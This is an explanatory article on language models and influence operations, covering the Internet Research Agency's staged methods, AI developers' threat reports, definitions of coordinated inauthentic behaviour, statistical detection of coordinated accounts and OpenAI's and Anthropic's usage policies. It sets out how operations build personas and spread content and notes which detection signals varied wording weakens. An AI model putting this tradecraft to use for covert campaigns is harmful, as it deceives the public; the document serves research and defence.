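# Language models and coordinated inauthentic behaviour: capability, usage policies and effect on influence operations

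## Influence operations and the argument about language models

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Governments, politicians, activists and companies for hire run such operations. They commonly use fake social media accounts, invented journalists and news sites that conceal their owners. Language models, computer programs that generate text by predicting one word after another, can now write the posts, make up the people who seem to be posting and help manage the accounts. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about whether this makes influence operations substantially more effective.

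The defining feature of an influence operation is concealment. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience", regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. A foreign ministry that argues its case under its own name is not running an influence operation, however slanted the case, but it would be if it published the same sentences under the name of an invented voter in Ohio. The sender can also be domestic. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas that had links to Brazilian lawmakers and were taking part in Brazilian politics. Platforms police much of this conduct as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which roughly means accounts or outlets working together while misleading people about who they are.

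### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media in the years around the 2016 US presidential election, before language models could do any of this work. Most of the public detail comes from the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), which indicted thirteen Russians and three companies. The indictment's claims are allegations, but other sources support them. Marat Mindiyarov, a former commenter at the agency, told the Associated Press, in MPR News' *Ex-workers at Russian 'troll factory' trust US indictment* (2018), that he found the charges credible because he had worked there. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019), described the agency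 as Kremlin-backed.

According to the grand jury, the money came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who controlled two related companies under the name Concord. By September 2016 the monthly budget that the agency submitted to Concord exceeded 73 million roubles (more than $1.25 million), though this also covered work aimed at Russians and at other countries. The agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. More than eighty employees worked on the United States, in a department sometimes called the "translator project".

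Their work had six stages: planning, building personas, writing content, distributing it, replying to people and reporting to superiors. A language model could do some of the work at each stage.

Planning began in 2014. Staff tracked the size of American groups that discussed politics, how often they posted and how many comments their posts drew. Two employees toured the United States for three weeks that June to gather intelligence. In 2016 a real activist from a Texas organisation, who thought the agency's staff were fellow Americans, advised them to focus on "purple states" such as Colorado, Virginia and Florida, and they began using the phrase. A language model could read and summarise thousands of public posts and suggest which audiences and themes to choose.

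The staff published under invented identities, or personas. Employees called "specialists" set up accounts that appeared to belong to Americans. On Twitter, they claimed to speak for a state political party through the account @TEN_GOP, which gained more than 100,000 followers. They also ran Facebook and Instagram pages with names such as Secured Borders, Blacktivist, United Muslims of America and Heart of Texas, many of which had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016. A language model could supply a name, a life story and a way of speaking for each persona.

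Much of the content was hard to distinguish from ordinary partisan material. One advertisement read, "Vote Republican, vote Trump, and support the Second Amendment." In February 2016 the agency instructed its specialists to criticise Hillary Clinton and the other candidates, except for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. In October an Instagram account called Woke Blacks suggested that black Americans would do better not to vote at all. The agency's reviewers checked that posts looked authentic, and in September one scolded the specialist behind Secured Borders for publishing too few attacks on Clinton. A language model could write such posts in idiomatic English and produce many more versions than a human specialist has time to write.

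Specialists worked day and night shifts that matched US time zones so that Americans would see the posts. The agency spent thousands of dollars a month on advertising, and its staff asked the administrators of large political groups to promote its events. Advertisements for a series of pro-Trump rallies in Florida in August 2016 reached more than 59,000 Facebook users in the state. On 12 November, after the election, the agency organised two rallies in New York, one supporting the president-elect and one protesting against him. A language model with access to posting software could publish at all hours and fit each post to its platform, but generating text does not by itself give an account followers.

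The staff also replied to people. Through a persona named Matt Skiber, they offered money to a real American to print posters and buy a megaphone, and through another account they persuaded a Trump campaign volunteer to provide signs. A language model could hold many such conversations at once, or write replies to the operation's own posts to make it seem that people read them.

Finally, the agency reported on its own work, with staff recording audience size, likes, comments and reposts for whole pages and single posts. A language model could turn these figures into a report for the agency's funders. Such reports deserve some suspicion whether or not a model writes them because, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, ambiguity about results has historically let intelligence agencies inflate the impact of their influence operations for bureaucratic gain.

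### Terms

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content that people pass on without that intent. For a rally in Washington in July 2016, the agency's staff recruited a real American to hold a sign with an invented quotation in which Clinton praised sharia law. The sign was disinformation, but a bystander who photographed it and shared the quotation in good faith would have been spreading misinformation.

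Propaganda, a broader term, is information that someone designs to shape perceptions in their own interest. It may be accurate, and its author may sign it. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people, as the agency did when it promoted its Florida rallies in the name of a patriotic community group. A front organisation is a news site, institute or charity that hides who controls it. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of the Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran with invented reporters. An editor who had received one of its articles became suspicious after noticing that the reporters plagiarised each other.

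An agent is a language model set up to take a series of actions, such as posting and replying, with little human direction. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its developer never sees what people do with it. If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported that operators had combined agents with open-weight models. Hundreds of agents running on Chinese models opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The campaigns were crude, but US officials said that agents had handled every stage.

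### From GPT-2 to the first threat reports

Concern about this use of language models predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could produce a page or more of coherent text, usually after a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abusive or fake posts and spam. It instead released a version with 117 million parameters, then one with 345 million in May, one with 774 million after that, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release, and explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

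Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics in the field had reacted largely negatively because they thought GPT-2 was nothing special and OpenAI had no good reason to hold it back. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and said that people in a Cornell University survey had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10.

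In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues, of Georgetown University, Stanford University and OpenAI, published a much fuller forecast, drawing on a workshop with thirty experts. They sorted the likely changes into actors, behaviour and content, a scheme Camille François had devised for disinformation. They expected lower costs to attract more propagandists of more kinds and to favour firms that run influence operations for paying clients. Campaigns would grow, existing tactics would become cheaper, and new ones would appear, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time. Messages would be more credible where propagandists lack the language or culture of their target. They would also be harder to discover, since investigators often catch an operation by finding the same text across many accounts. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to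 influence operations, but left open how operators would use them and with what effect.

Evidence from practice began to arrive in May 2024, when OpenAI published *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, a threat report, or developer's account of misuse it has found and stopped. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* called it the first major move of this kind by an AI company rather than a social media platform. Over three months, OpenAI had disrupted five operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by an Israeli company. Between them, the operators had used its models for most of the stages that the Internet Research Agency once staffed with people. They summarised social media posts, wrote comments and articles, and generated replies to their own posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, a shorter account published the same day,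 adds that they also used the models to make up names and biographies for accounts.

OpenAI rated the five operations on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations in six categories by how far their content spreads. None scored above Category 2, which means activity on several platforms that does not spread to authentic audiences. OpenAI concluded that one must "distinguish between effort and effect".

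### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that language models have changed influence operations for the worse can be set out as follows.

1. Language models raise an operation's output or cut its cost.
2. They can run many accounts in coordination.
3. The text they generate persuades people at least as well as human propaganda does.
4. That text reaches real audiences.
5. Developers' rules and detection do not stop it.

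Therefore, language models make influence operations substantially more effective.

The conclusion is about uplift, which is what an operation can do with AI beyond what it could do without it. Finding an effective operation whose staff used a language model is therefore not enough to show uplift.

People who are worried tend to start from premise 1. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, spoke of an efficiency, speed and scale "that we've never seen before". Goldstein and colleagues give the economic reasoning. Suppose an operator pays writers and reviewers w an hour, a writer produces h posts an hour, and a reviewer can check r machine-written posts an hour, of which a share p is usable. A human-written post costs w/h. A reviewer must read 1/p machine-written posts on average to find a usable one,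 so each usable post costs (c + w/r)/p, where c is the price of generating a post. If c is negligible, the model is cheaper when r/h > 1/p. For example, if one post in five is usable, the model saves money when a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time a writer takes to produce one.

Premise 2 has drawn more attention since agents became capable, and the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described are the kind of case that people worry about. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) emphasises premises 3 and 5. It argues that bot farms used to need a lot of labour and their repetitive posts gave them away, but that AI has eroded many of these advantages for the people trying to detect them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that operators may use different models at different points in their work, so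 a ban by one developer need not end an operation.

Sceptics usually accept premise 1 and challenge premise 4. OpenAI did so in 2024, arguing that generated content needs a distribution system and has to compete with everything real people post. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, has argued on the Lawfare podcast that collective fear of influence operations works as a feedback loop, drawing more players into the business. Some sceptics also dispute premise 5. In the week of OpenAI's first report, according to KQED, Meta said that the use of AI had not affected its ability to disrupt the operations it finds.

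The argument depends on premise 4 differently than on its other premises. An operation changes opinion only through people who see its content, so its effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average effect on each. If it reaches no one, it has no effect, however cheap, well coordinated and persuasive its posts are. Fake accounts that reply to one another do not add to its reach, which counts only real people outside the operation.

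Another, less obvious difficulty is that Premise 4 could mean either that generated text reaches some real people or that it reaches more of them than the operation would have reached without AI. Suppose a human-run operation's posts reach 10,000 strangers and change the minds of 100 of them. With a language model, it publishes ten times as many posts. If the same 10,000 strangers see them and the text is equally persuasive, the operation still changes 100 minds, so it is cheaper but no more effective. The wording of Premise 3 is only "at least as well", so the conclusion "substantially more effective" requires either a larger audience or text that is clearly better than what human propagandists write.

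Not all influence operations aim to persuade. Goldstein and colleagues point out that some try to distract people from an unwelcome story, and others try to damage trust in everything people read. Distraction needs an audience as much as persuasion does, because a post can't distract people who never see it. An operation that damages trust may not need its own audience, since one that almost nobody noticed could still make people suspicious of genuine sources once newspapers have exposed it. But in that case the audience came from the press coverage, and it is far from clear that a language model made the difference.

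However, Premise 4 does not require a large audience. Letters from invented constituents might matter if a dozen legislators read them. The content also does not have to spread through social media. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported concern that foreign governments will try to plant material where AI chatbots pick it up and repeat it in their answers, where it would reach people who never saw a fake account.

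The conclusion depends less on the remaining premises. Even if models saved no money, an operation could still gain by showing better text to a larger audience. If models could not coordinate accounts, a single convincing persona with a real following might have as much effect. If developers and platforms stopped most operations, the conclusion would still hold for the rest.

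## The meaning of coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour began as an enforcement category at Facebook. The company introduced the term on 31 July 2018, when it removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts without saying which group or country had run them (Facebook, 2018). That April, it had removed another batch of accounts solely because the Internet Research Agency controlled them, according to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and Douek, 2021). By July it had a rule about conduct, which it could enforce without saying who was responsible.

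### Facebook's definition and Meta's

In December 2018, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy published a video explaining the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (Gleicher, 2018). The term applied when several Pages or people worked together to "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing", as quoted by InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations. Read literally, this definition includes harmless deception, such as planning a surprise party.

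The written rule that followed was narrower. It required several accounts, Pages or groups, which the company calls assets, "working in concert", with fake accounts central to the operation. A later version added that the operators must primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Facebook's parent company, called Meta since 2021, dropped that requirement in its latest rewrite, which it announced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

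Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines two offences. Inauthentic behaviour is complex deception that relies on a set of connected fake assets "controlled by the same individual or individuals" to mislead Meta or its users, or to escape enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is more serious. It covers "particularly sophisticated forms of Inauthentic Behavior where false identities are central to the operation", provided that the operators also use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look genuine. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour more simply, as networks of assets that work together to mislead people "using false identities".

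The rewrite widened the coordinated category in one respect. The previous wording required an attempt to manipulate public debate, so it left out a ring of invented doctors who promote a diet pill, which the present wording can include. However, the list of forbidden deceptions is now shorter. It used to include misleading people about the popularity of content or about an account's purpose or ownership, but now covers only the identity or origin of an audience or of whatever the account represents. Meta's advertising rule still forbids advertisers to deceive people about popularity or purpose.

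The company judges behaviour mainly because content is a poor guide to whether a post is inauthentic. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) wrote that most of what these campaigns post "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic speakers. For example, millions of Americans could have sincerely written the Internet Research Agency's advertisement urging people to vote Republican and support the Second Amendment, and a rule against its content would have silenced them too. The policy is also convenient for the company. Kalenský, in an article for Disinfo Portal, points out that leaving content alone lets platforms dismiss the complaint that they act as a "Ministry of Truth". However, the rule does nothing about people who lie under their own names.

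### Actors, behaviour and content

A campaign can be objectionable because of who runs it, how they run it or what they publish. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, François (2019) called these manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns and hide their identity and intent. Deceptive behaviour covers techniques, from automated accounts to paid engagement, that make a few people seem to have the impact of many. Harmful content includes hate speech, health misinformation and doctored images. François observed that public debate in the United States had focused mostly on actors, technology companies on behaviour and governments on content.

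Evidence about the content, the coordination between accounts and the operator behind them can emerge at very different times. On 11 September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. It became clear only later that the accounts had been coordinated to simulate a local panic, and technology companies and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency had operated them.

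Outsiders also have to take much of a finding on trust, because they can read the posts but the platform holds most of the information about the behaviour and the actors. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts. The posts included hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook said it had not based its decision on the content.

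Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* added degree and effect to François's scheme. Meta's definition includes neither, so a network that nobody reads can meet it as fully as one with a million followers. Meta has traced 53 of the networks it removed to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China, but these figures don't measure how many people any of the networks influenced.

### The two conditions

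Meta's wording requires only a network with a common controller, who can be one person, although the word "coordination" suggests people making a plan together. Researchers usually cannot see who controls an account, so they rely on a looser criterion. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) adopts a definition from the literature, in which coordination is unexpected, suspicious or exceptional similarity between users. Similar accounts do not always share a controller, and accounts that share one are not always similar. Two strangers who dislike the same politician may post alike without any plan, and a careful operator may run two accounts that barely resemble each other. Earlier studies also found little or no correlation between coordinated accounts and automated ones.

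Inauthenticity can take several forms. The most obvious is a false identity, such as Matt Skiber, the friendly American who offered to pay for a megaphone but did not exist. In hidden sponsorship, the speaker is real but conceals that someone else is paying or giving directions. Sources can also appear independent when they answer to the same people. The journalist Judd Legum found 14 large and purportedly independent Facebook pages that promoted the Daily Wire, a conservative website, in part by publishing the same articles at the same time with the same text. Facebook replied that this did not meet its threshold because the accounts were not fake.

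Meta's present rule centres on false identity, and hidden sponsorship or false independence seems to count only when a false identity is involved. It can be hard to say whose identity has to be false. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes freelancers in Africa who ran Pages that posed as local media and promoted Russian interests, seemingly without knowing that they were working for people in Russia. The freelancers were real local people, but Meta still treated the cases as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, presumably because the Pages were not what they appeared to be. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the research, similarly bases authenticity on how participants present themselves to people outside the group. Their intent is a less practical test because outsiders rarely know it.

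### Disinformation, propaganda, astroturfing and spam

Disinformation is defined by its content and intent, propaganda by its purpose, and astroturfing by a false appearance of popular support. Spam is unwanted material posted in bulk, usually for money. The table applies the definitions to six invented cases.

| Example | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Disinformation | Propaganda | Astroturfing | Spam |
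|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office secretly runs forty fake residents, who post only accurate crime figures to win support for a new police power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One office secretly runs a dozen fake journalists, who circulate a forged letter from a minister | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A candidate, under their own name, repeats a claim of vote fraud that they know is false | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
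| A ministry publishes a signed and accurate film about its new hospitals | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A builder pays real people to pose as concerned neighbours at a council meeting, where they make only true points about the plans | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shop posts the same genuine discount link under thousands of unrelated videos | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The forty fake residents show why the distinction matters. Every figure they post is true, so a fact-checker would have nothing to correct, yet readers come away believing that forty of their neighbours support the new power. The word "disinformation" could defensibly cover this network too, since a fake profile is itself false content. But every campaign with fake accounts would then count as disinformation, and we would need another word for campaigns whose message is false.

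Spam is the hardest of the four to separate from coordinated inauthentic behaviour in practice, because spammers use fake accounts too. In 2019 Facebook put financially motivated amplification in the lesser category of inauthentic behaviour if it did not mainly rely on fake accounts. It is not clear that someone who runs ten thousand fake accounts to sell sunglasses belongs in that category.

### Four hard cases

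Coda Story reported that in June 2020 K-pop fans flooded #whitelivesmatter and other far-right hashtags with music videos and GIFs to stop campaigns there from spreading. The fans coordinated, but they were real people posting as themselves, so this was not coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

A stunt from the same month is harder to classify. A Democratic activist in Iowa posted a video asking people to register for free tickets to Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa and then stay away. About 6,200 people turned up at an arena with 19,000 seats, according to Fortune (2020), though it is debatable whether the stunt affected attendance. Participants deleted their videos after a day or two to conceal the plan and swapped advice on getting phone numbers to sign up with fake details. Although this was coordinated and deceptive, Facebook's head of security said that it would fall outside the company's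 definition because the participants had not used fake accounts or misled users of the platform itself.

**Volunteers who post a party's script under their own names** fall outside Meta's present definition because they have not lied about who they are. Readers may still think the messages are more spontaneous than they are, and if the party wants them to think so, it is astroturfing. A few extra facts could bring such a case under the definition. In September 2020 Facebook and Twitter acted against accounts associated with Turning Point Action, an affiliate of a conservative youth organisation. *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* (McGregor, 2020) explains that The Washington Post had reported a broad coordinated effort, mostly of comments and replies that cast doubt on the election and played down Covid-19. Facebook classified that network as coordinated inauthentic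 behaviour.

**Undisclosed paid influencers** post under their real names but hide their sponsor. Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign paid influencers to post memes, and platforms had to work out how to respond. An influencer with a genuine account isn't using a false identity, so Meta's current definition probably doesn't apply unless the money also pays for fake accounts. Other rules may apply. For example, Facebook eventually said that the pages promoting the Daily Wire had broken its rules on branded content.

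One person who runs a thousand model-written personas should count as engaging in coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because this is a clear case of a fake crowd. A definition that required at least two people to coordinate would exclude it, since the personas have no plans of their own. It is better to say that the accounts are coordinated and that their operator coordinates them, which is how Meta's wording about a common controller works. The same answer seems right when the personas are agents that choose for themselves which accounts to support, because someone still set them up and gave them a common goal. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents that made such choices. An operator who puts all their effort into one convincing persona is running an influence operation but not engaging in coordinated inauthentic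 behaviour, because there is no network.

### Objections to the term

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), complained that "no one really knows what it means". It is unclear how many accounts make a network, or whether hiding one's financial ties is enough to make an account fake. Coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, so someone has to decide how much is too much, and Douek argues that the technical-sounding phrase hides this value judgement. Many people who see the Tulsa stunt as harmless fun would feel differently if QAnon conspiracy theorists did the same to a Biden rally. *Hoodwinked* (2020), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, similarly describes the policy as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery".

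Douek also charges that companies apply the category selectively. François and Douek found considerable evidence for this by comparing platforms' disclosures. Facebook reported domestic American networks linked to Turning Point USA and to Roger Stone, a political consultant. Both networks had spread across several platforms, but neither appeared in the equivalent disclosures from Google or Twitter. Spamouflage, a China-based political operation that researchers named for its spam-like methods, appeared in Google's and Twitter's disclosures but not in Facebook's. Different rules partly explain these gaps, since Twitter's public archive included only operations it could link to a state. But Twitter included Spamouflage in that archive without any public acknowledgement that a state was behind it.

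François and Douek also describe incentives to misclassify. A company that finds coordinated inauthentic behaviour is expected to publish details of the campaign, whereas spam removals are reported only as part of a large total. The company can therefore avoid scrutiny by calling a campaign spam, or look vigilant by calling spam an influence operation. Governments can exploit the category too. Facebook removed a network that people associated with the French military had used to target audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic. Politico then revealed that the French government had been sending Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns in Africa.

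Platforms usually answer that precise public thresholds would show operators how to stay just below them. Douek accepts the trade-off but doubts that the platforms have struck the right balance. Facebook made a start with *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), in which Gleicher shared examples of deception that fell short of the coordinated category, including grey areas, and promised more. Facebook had not published a second report a year later.

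A better reply is that a term can have clear cases even if its boundaries are vague. The Internet Research Agency's American personas qualify under every version of the definition. Facebook's decisions about Tulsa and the Daily Wire pages also followed the principle that there must be fake accounts. This reply answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of selective enforcement, because outsiders often can't check which accounts are fake. The current wording also brings back some vagueness, because Meta has not published a threshold for "particularly sophisticated".

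Kate Starbird, a researcher at the University of Washington, argued in *Disinformation's Spread* (2019) that disinformation is less clear-cut than talk of coordinated inauthentic behaviour suggests, because campaigns mix orchestrated activity with the activity of real people who believe the message and spread it without knowing that they are helping. The Texan activist who advised the Internet Research Agency to focus on "purple states" was one of these unknowing helpers. A search for false identities will find the operators' accounts but miss the believers, who may do most of the spreading. Kalenský cites research from the same university as evidence that the behaviour-only approach has clear weaknesses.

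CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) reports Facebook's position that the term requires fake accounts and that real people often share an operation's memes unwittingly. This seems right about people who share a misleading meme sincerely. They have not deceived anyone about who they are, and it would be strange to ban them for having been taken in. Facebook later wrote a separate rule against "coordinated social harm" by organised groups of real people. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that Facebook used this rule in September 2021 to shut down much of a network promoting Querdenken, a German movement that opposed Covid restrictions. Meta's 2025 rewrite, by contrast, allows genuine communities that an operation has infiltrated to stay up while Meta removes the operators.

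Starbird's point shows that a campaign can continue after its fake accounts are removed, and that a count of those accounts leaves out many of the people who spread its message, though it does not show that the definition is wrong.

### Measuring coordination

Researchers outside the platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method. Researchers pick a type of behaviour that would be suspicious if many accounts shared it, such as posting the same links or images, and list which accounts did what. They then score the overlap between each pair of accounts, discard pairs with low scores, and treat the groups that remain connected as candidates for coordination.

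A common score is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items that both accounts shared divided by the number that at least one of them shared:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose account A shared items {1, 2, 3, 4} and account B shared items {2, 3, 4, 5}. Together they shared five different items, three of them in common, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the method links them. Many researchers also require the accounts to act within a short time of each other. If only shares within five minutes of each other count as matches, and B shared item 4 two days after A did, two of the five items match. The score falls to 0.4, and the method no longer links the accounts.

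The result therefore depends heavily on choices that have no agreed standard. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used a five-minute window and kept pairs above the 98th percentile of similarity. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the top one in 100,000 scores. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) combined several signals, including shared links, identical sequences of hashtags, similar text and rapid reposts. Using a language model to word every post differently would weaken the text signal but would not by itself change the links or the timing.

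A genuine movement can easily pass the same threshold. Suppose a campaign group emails its supporters five links at nine in the morning. One supporter shares the first four and another shares the last four, both within five minutes. Their score is 3/5, the same as that of two fake accounts with one operator. Similarly, in one of Pacheco and colleagues' case studies, the largest group that the method flagged consisted of 404 accounts using an app from a gun-control campaign.

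One partial remedy is to give popular items less weight, since two accounts sharing something that everyone is sharing is not suspicious. In a set of 1,000 accounts, each item could be weighted by ln(1,000/n), where n is the number of accounts that shared it. If 500 accounts shared each of items 2, 3 and 4, those items get a weight of 0.69. If only ten shared each of items 1 and 5, those get 4.61. The weighted overlap between A and B is then (3 × 0.69) / (3 × 0.69 + 2 × 4.61), or about 0.18, well below the threshold. But this does not help the supporters who received the email, because if the same few people shared all five links, the links have equal weight and the score is still 0.6.

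In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculate a p-value for each pair of accounts, which is the probability that independent accounts would act at least as closely together in time as that pair did. The result depends on how independent behaviour is modelled. One of their four models preserves only the period over which each account is usually active, so two people who react quickly to the same viral post look synchronised. Another draws each account's times from the times at which everyone shared the item, so a shared rush to a viral post no longer counts as evidence of coordination. Across 26 known operations, the choice of model changed how detectable most types of coordination appeared to be.

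They also work out how strong the signal has to be. They score each pair as −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts, and write μ for the average score within a coordinated group. In a large population, an exhaustive search can detect a group of k accounts among n when

μ > 2√(ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 50 can be detected at a μ of about 0.66 and a group of ten at about 1.75, so small operations have to be much more synchronised before anyone can find them. Combining independent types of behaviour lowers the required signal, and four equally informative types halve it.

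Grouping methods return groups even from random data, so finding a tightly connected group is not enough to show coordination. Iannucci and colleagues found that their search methods returned significantly dense groups even when those methods had failed to recover the operation. They also cite work by Pantè and colleagues, who added ordinary users for comparison and found no statistical evidence of the coordination between states that earlier studies had suggested.

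Even a perfect score would establish only coordination. *Israel-Hamas War on X* uses a strict threshold but still describes the groups it found as potential campaigns or factions. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) labels accounts in its British election data as coordinated but deliberately not as inauthentic, because the data cannot show whether the accounts are genuine. The TikTok study looked for separate evidence of inauthenticity, such as automatically generated usernames and generic profiles. That evidence is only suggestive, because many real people never change the username they are given.

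## What developers' usage policies prohibit

Researchers who work with platform data can see that accounts behave alike, but usually not who runs them. An AI developer, by contrast, can see one user ask for forty biographies of invented voters, but cannot follow those biographies to the accounts that later use them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how Anthropic may see an operation while its operators are still planning it and choosing their targets, but loses sight of it once the content goes live.

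A usage policy sets out what a developer's models may be used for, and it has to apply before there is any network of accounts to measure. New versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies took effect in November 2026. Both companies prohibit covert influence operations, but they differ on what counts as one and on how they treat open political campaigning.

### The rules in force

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using the company's services "to manipulate or deceive people". The examples include "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", where demobilisation means discouraging people from taking part. The policies do not use the terms disinformation, influence operation or coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but a user who runs a network of fake voters still breaks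 the rule against deceit.

OpenAI gives most of the detail of its rules on politics in a help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, think up slogans, summarise polls or plan its budget. It may not use ChatGPT to mass-produce emails, posts or comments, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. Messages tailored to individuals or groups are prohibited even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. OpenAI also prohibits fake endorsements, fake voter letters and other astroturfing. The restrictions apply to every user, including people with no official role in a campaign.

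OpenAI does not specify how many messages count as "scaled". Its help page advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates "scaled messaging content" or automates distribution, but this repeats the term without defining it. The rule presumably allows a volunteer to request one Facebook post and prohibits a firm from ordering 5,000, but the threshold between them is unclear.

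The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy's rules on disinformation forbid users to create or spread misleading information about people, organisations, events or laws, or conspiratorial narratives meant to target a particular group. They also forbid fake personas that mislead an audience about where content comes from. Parody, satire and fiction are allowed if the user clearly discloses them.

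Users can break the rules on "Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity" without producing any false content. They may not operate fake personas, media outlets or organisations to mislead people about their origin, "how widely a view is held", or whether people are talking to a human. They also may not hide who is sponsoring a message meant to influence the public or officials, or spread content through outlets that only appear to be independent. These rules cover some deceptions that Meta's platform rule now leaves out, such as false popularity and hidden sponsorship of people who post under their real names. They also apply to a single persona, whereas coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires a network.

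Two further clauses deal with newer practices. One forbids planting material of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems will draw on it, for example by setting up several supposedly unconnected websites that corroborate the same claim. The other forbids influence-as-a-service, which means running influence operations for paying clients. Users may not build tools for deceptive campaigns or sell such campaigns as a product, so a firm can break the rules without publishing any posts. This clause lists "coordinated inauthentic behavior" among the things a forbidden tool might enable, but does not define the term.

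Anthropic's rules on democratic processes forbid impersonation of candidates or election authorities, false claims about parties or voting procedures, and deception or intimidation that keeps people from voting. They also forbid mass automated messages to voters or officials that conceal their artificial origin. They do not forbid campaigning, and in an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic listed creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil.

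Anthropic's rules on fraud and abuse prohibit users from circumventing "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Read literally, this covers every platform's rules, so someone who uses Claude to get round Facebook's ban on fake accounts breaks Anthropic's policy as well as Facebook's.

The table shows what each group of rules requires before a use counts as a breach.

| Rules | False content? | Hidden source? | Coordination or scale? | Political purpose? | Intent to mislead? | Ordinary campaigning allowed? |
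|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deceit and impersonation | No | No | No | No | Implied by "deceit" | Yes |
| OpenAI: political campaigning | No | No | Yes, scale | Yes | No | Only human-directed work |
| Anthropic: disinformation | In some clauses | In the persona clause | No | No | In the persona clause | Yes |
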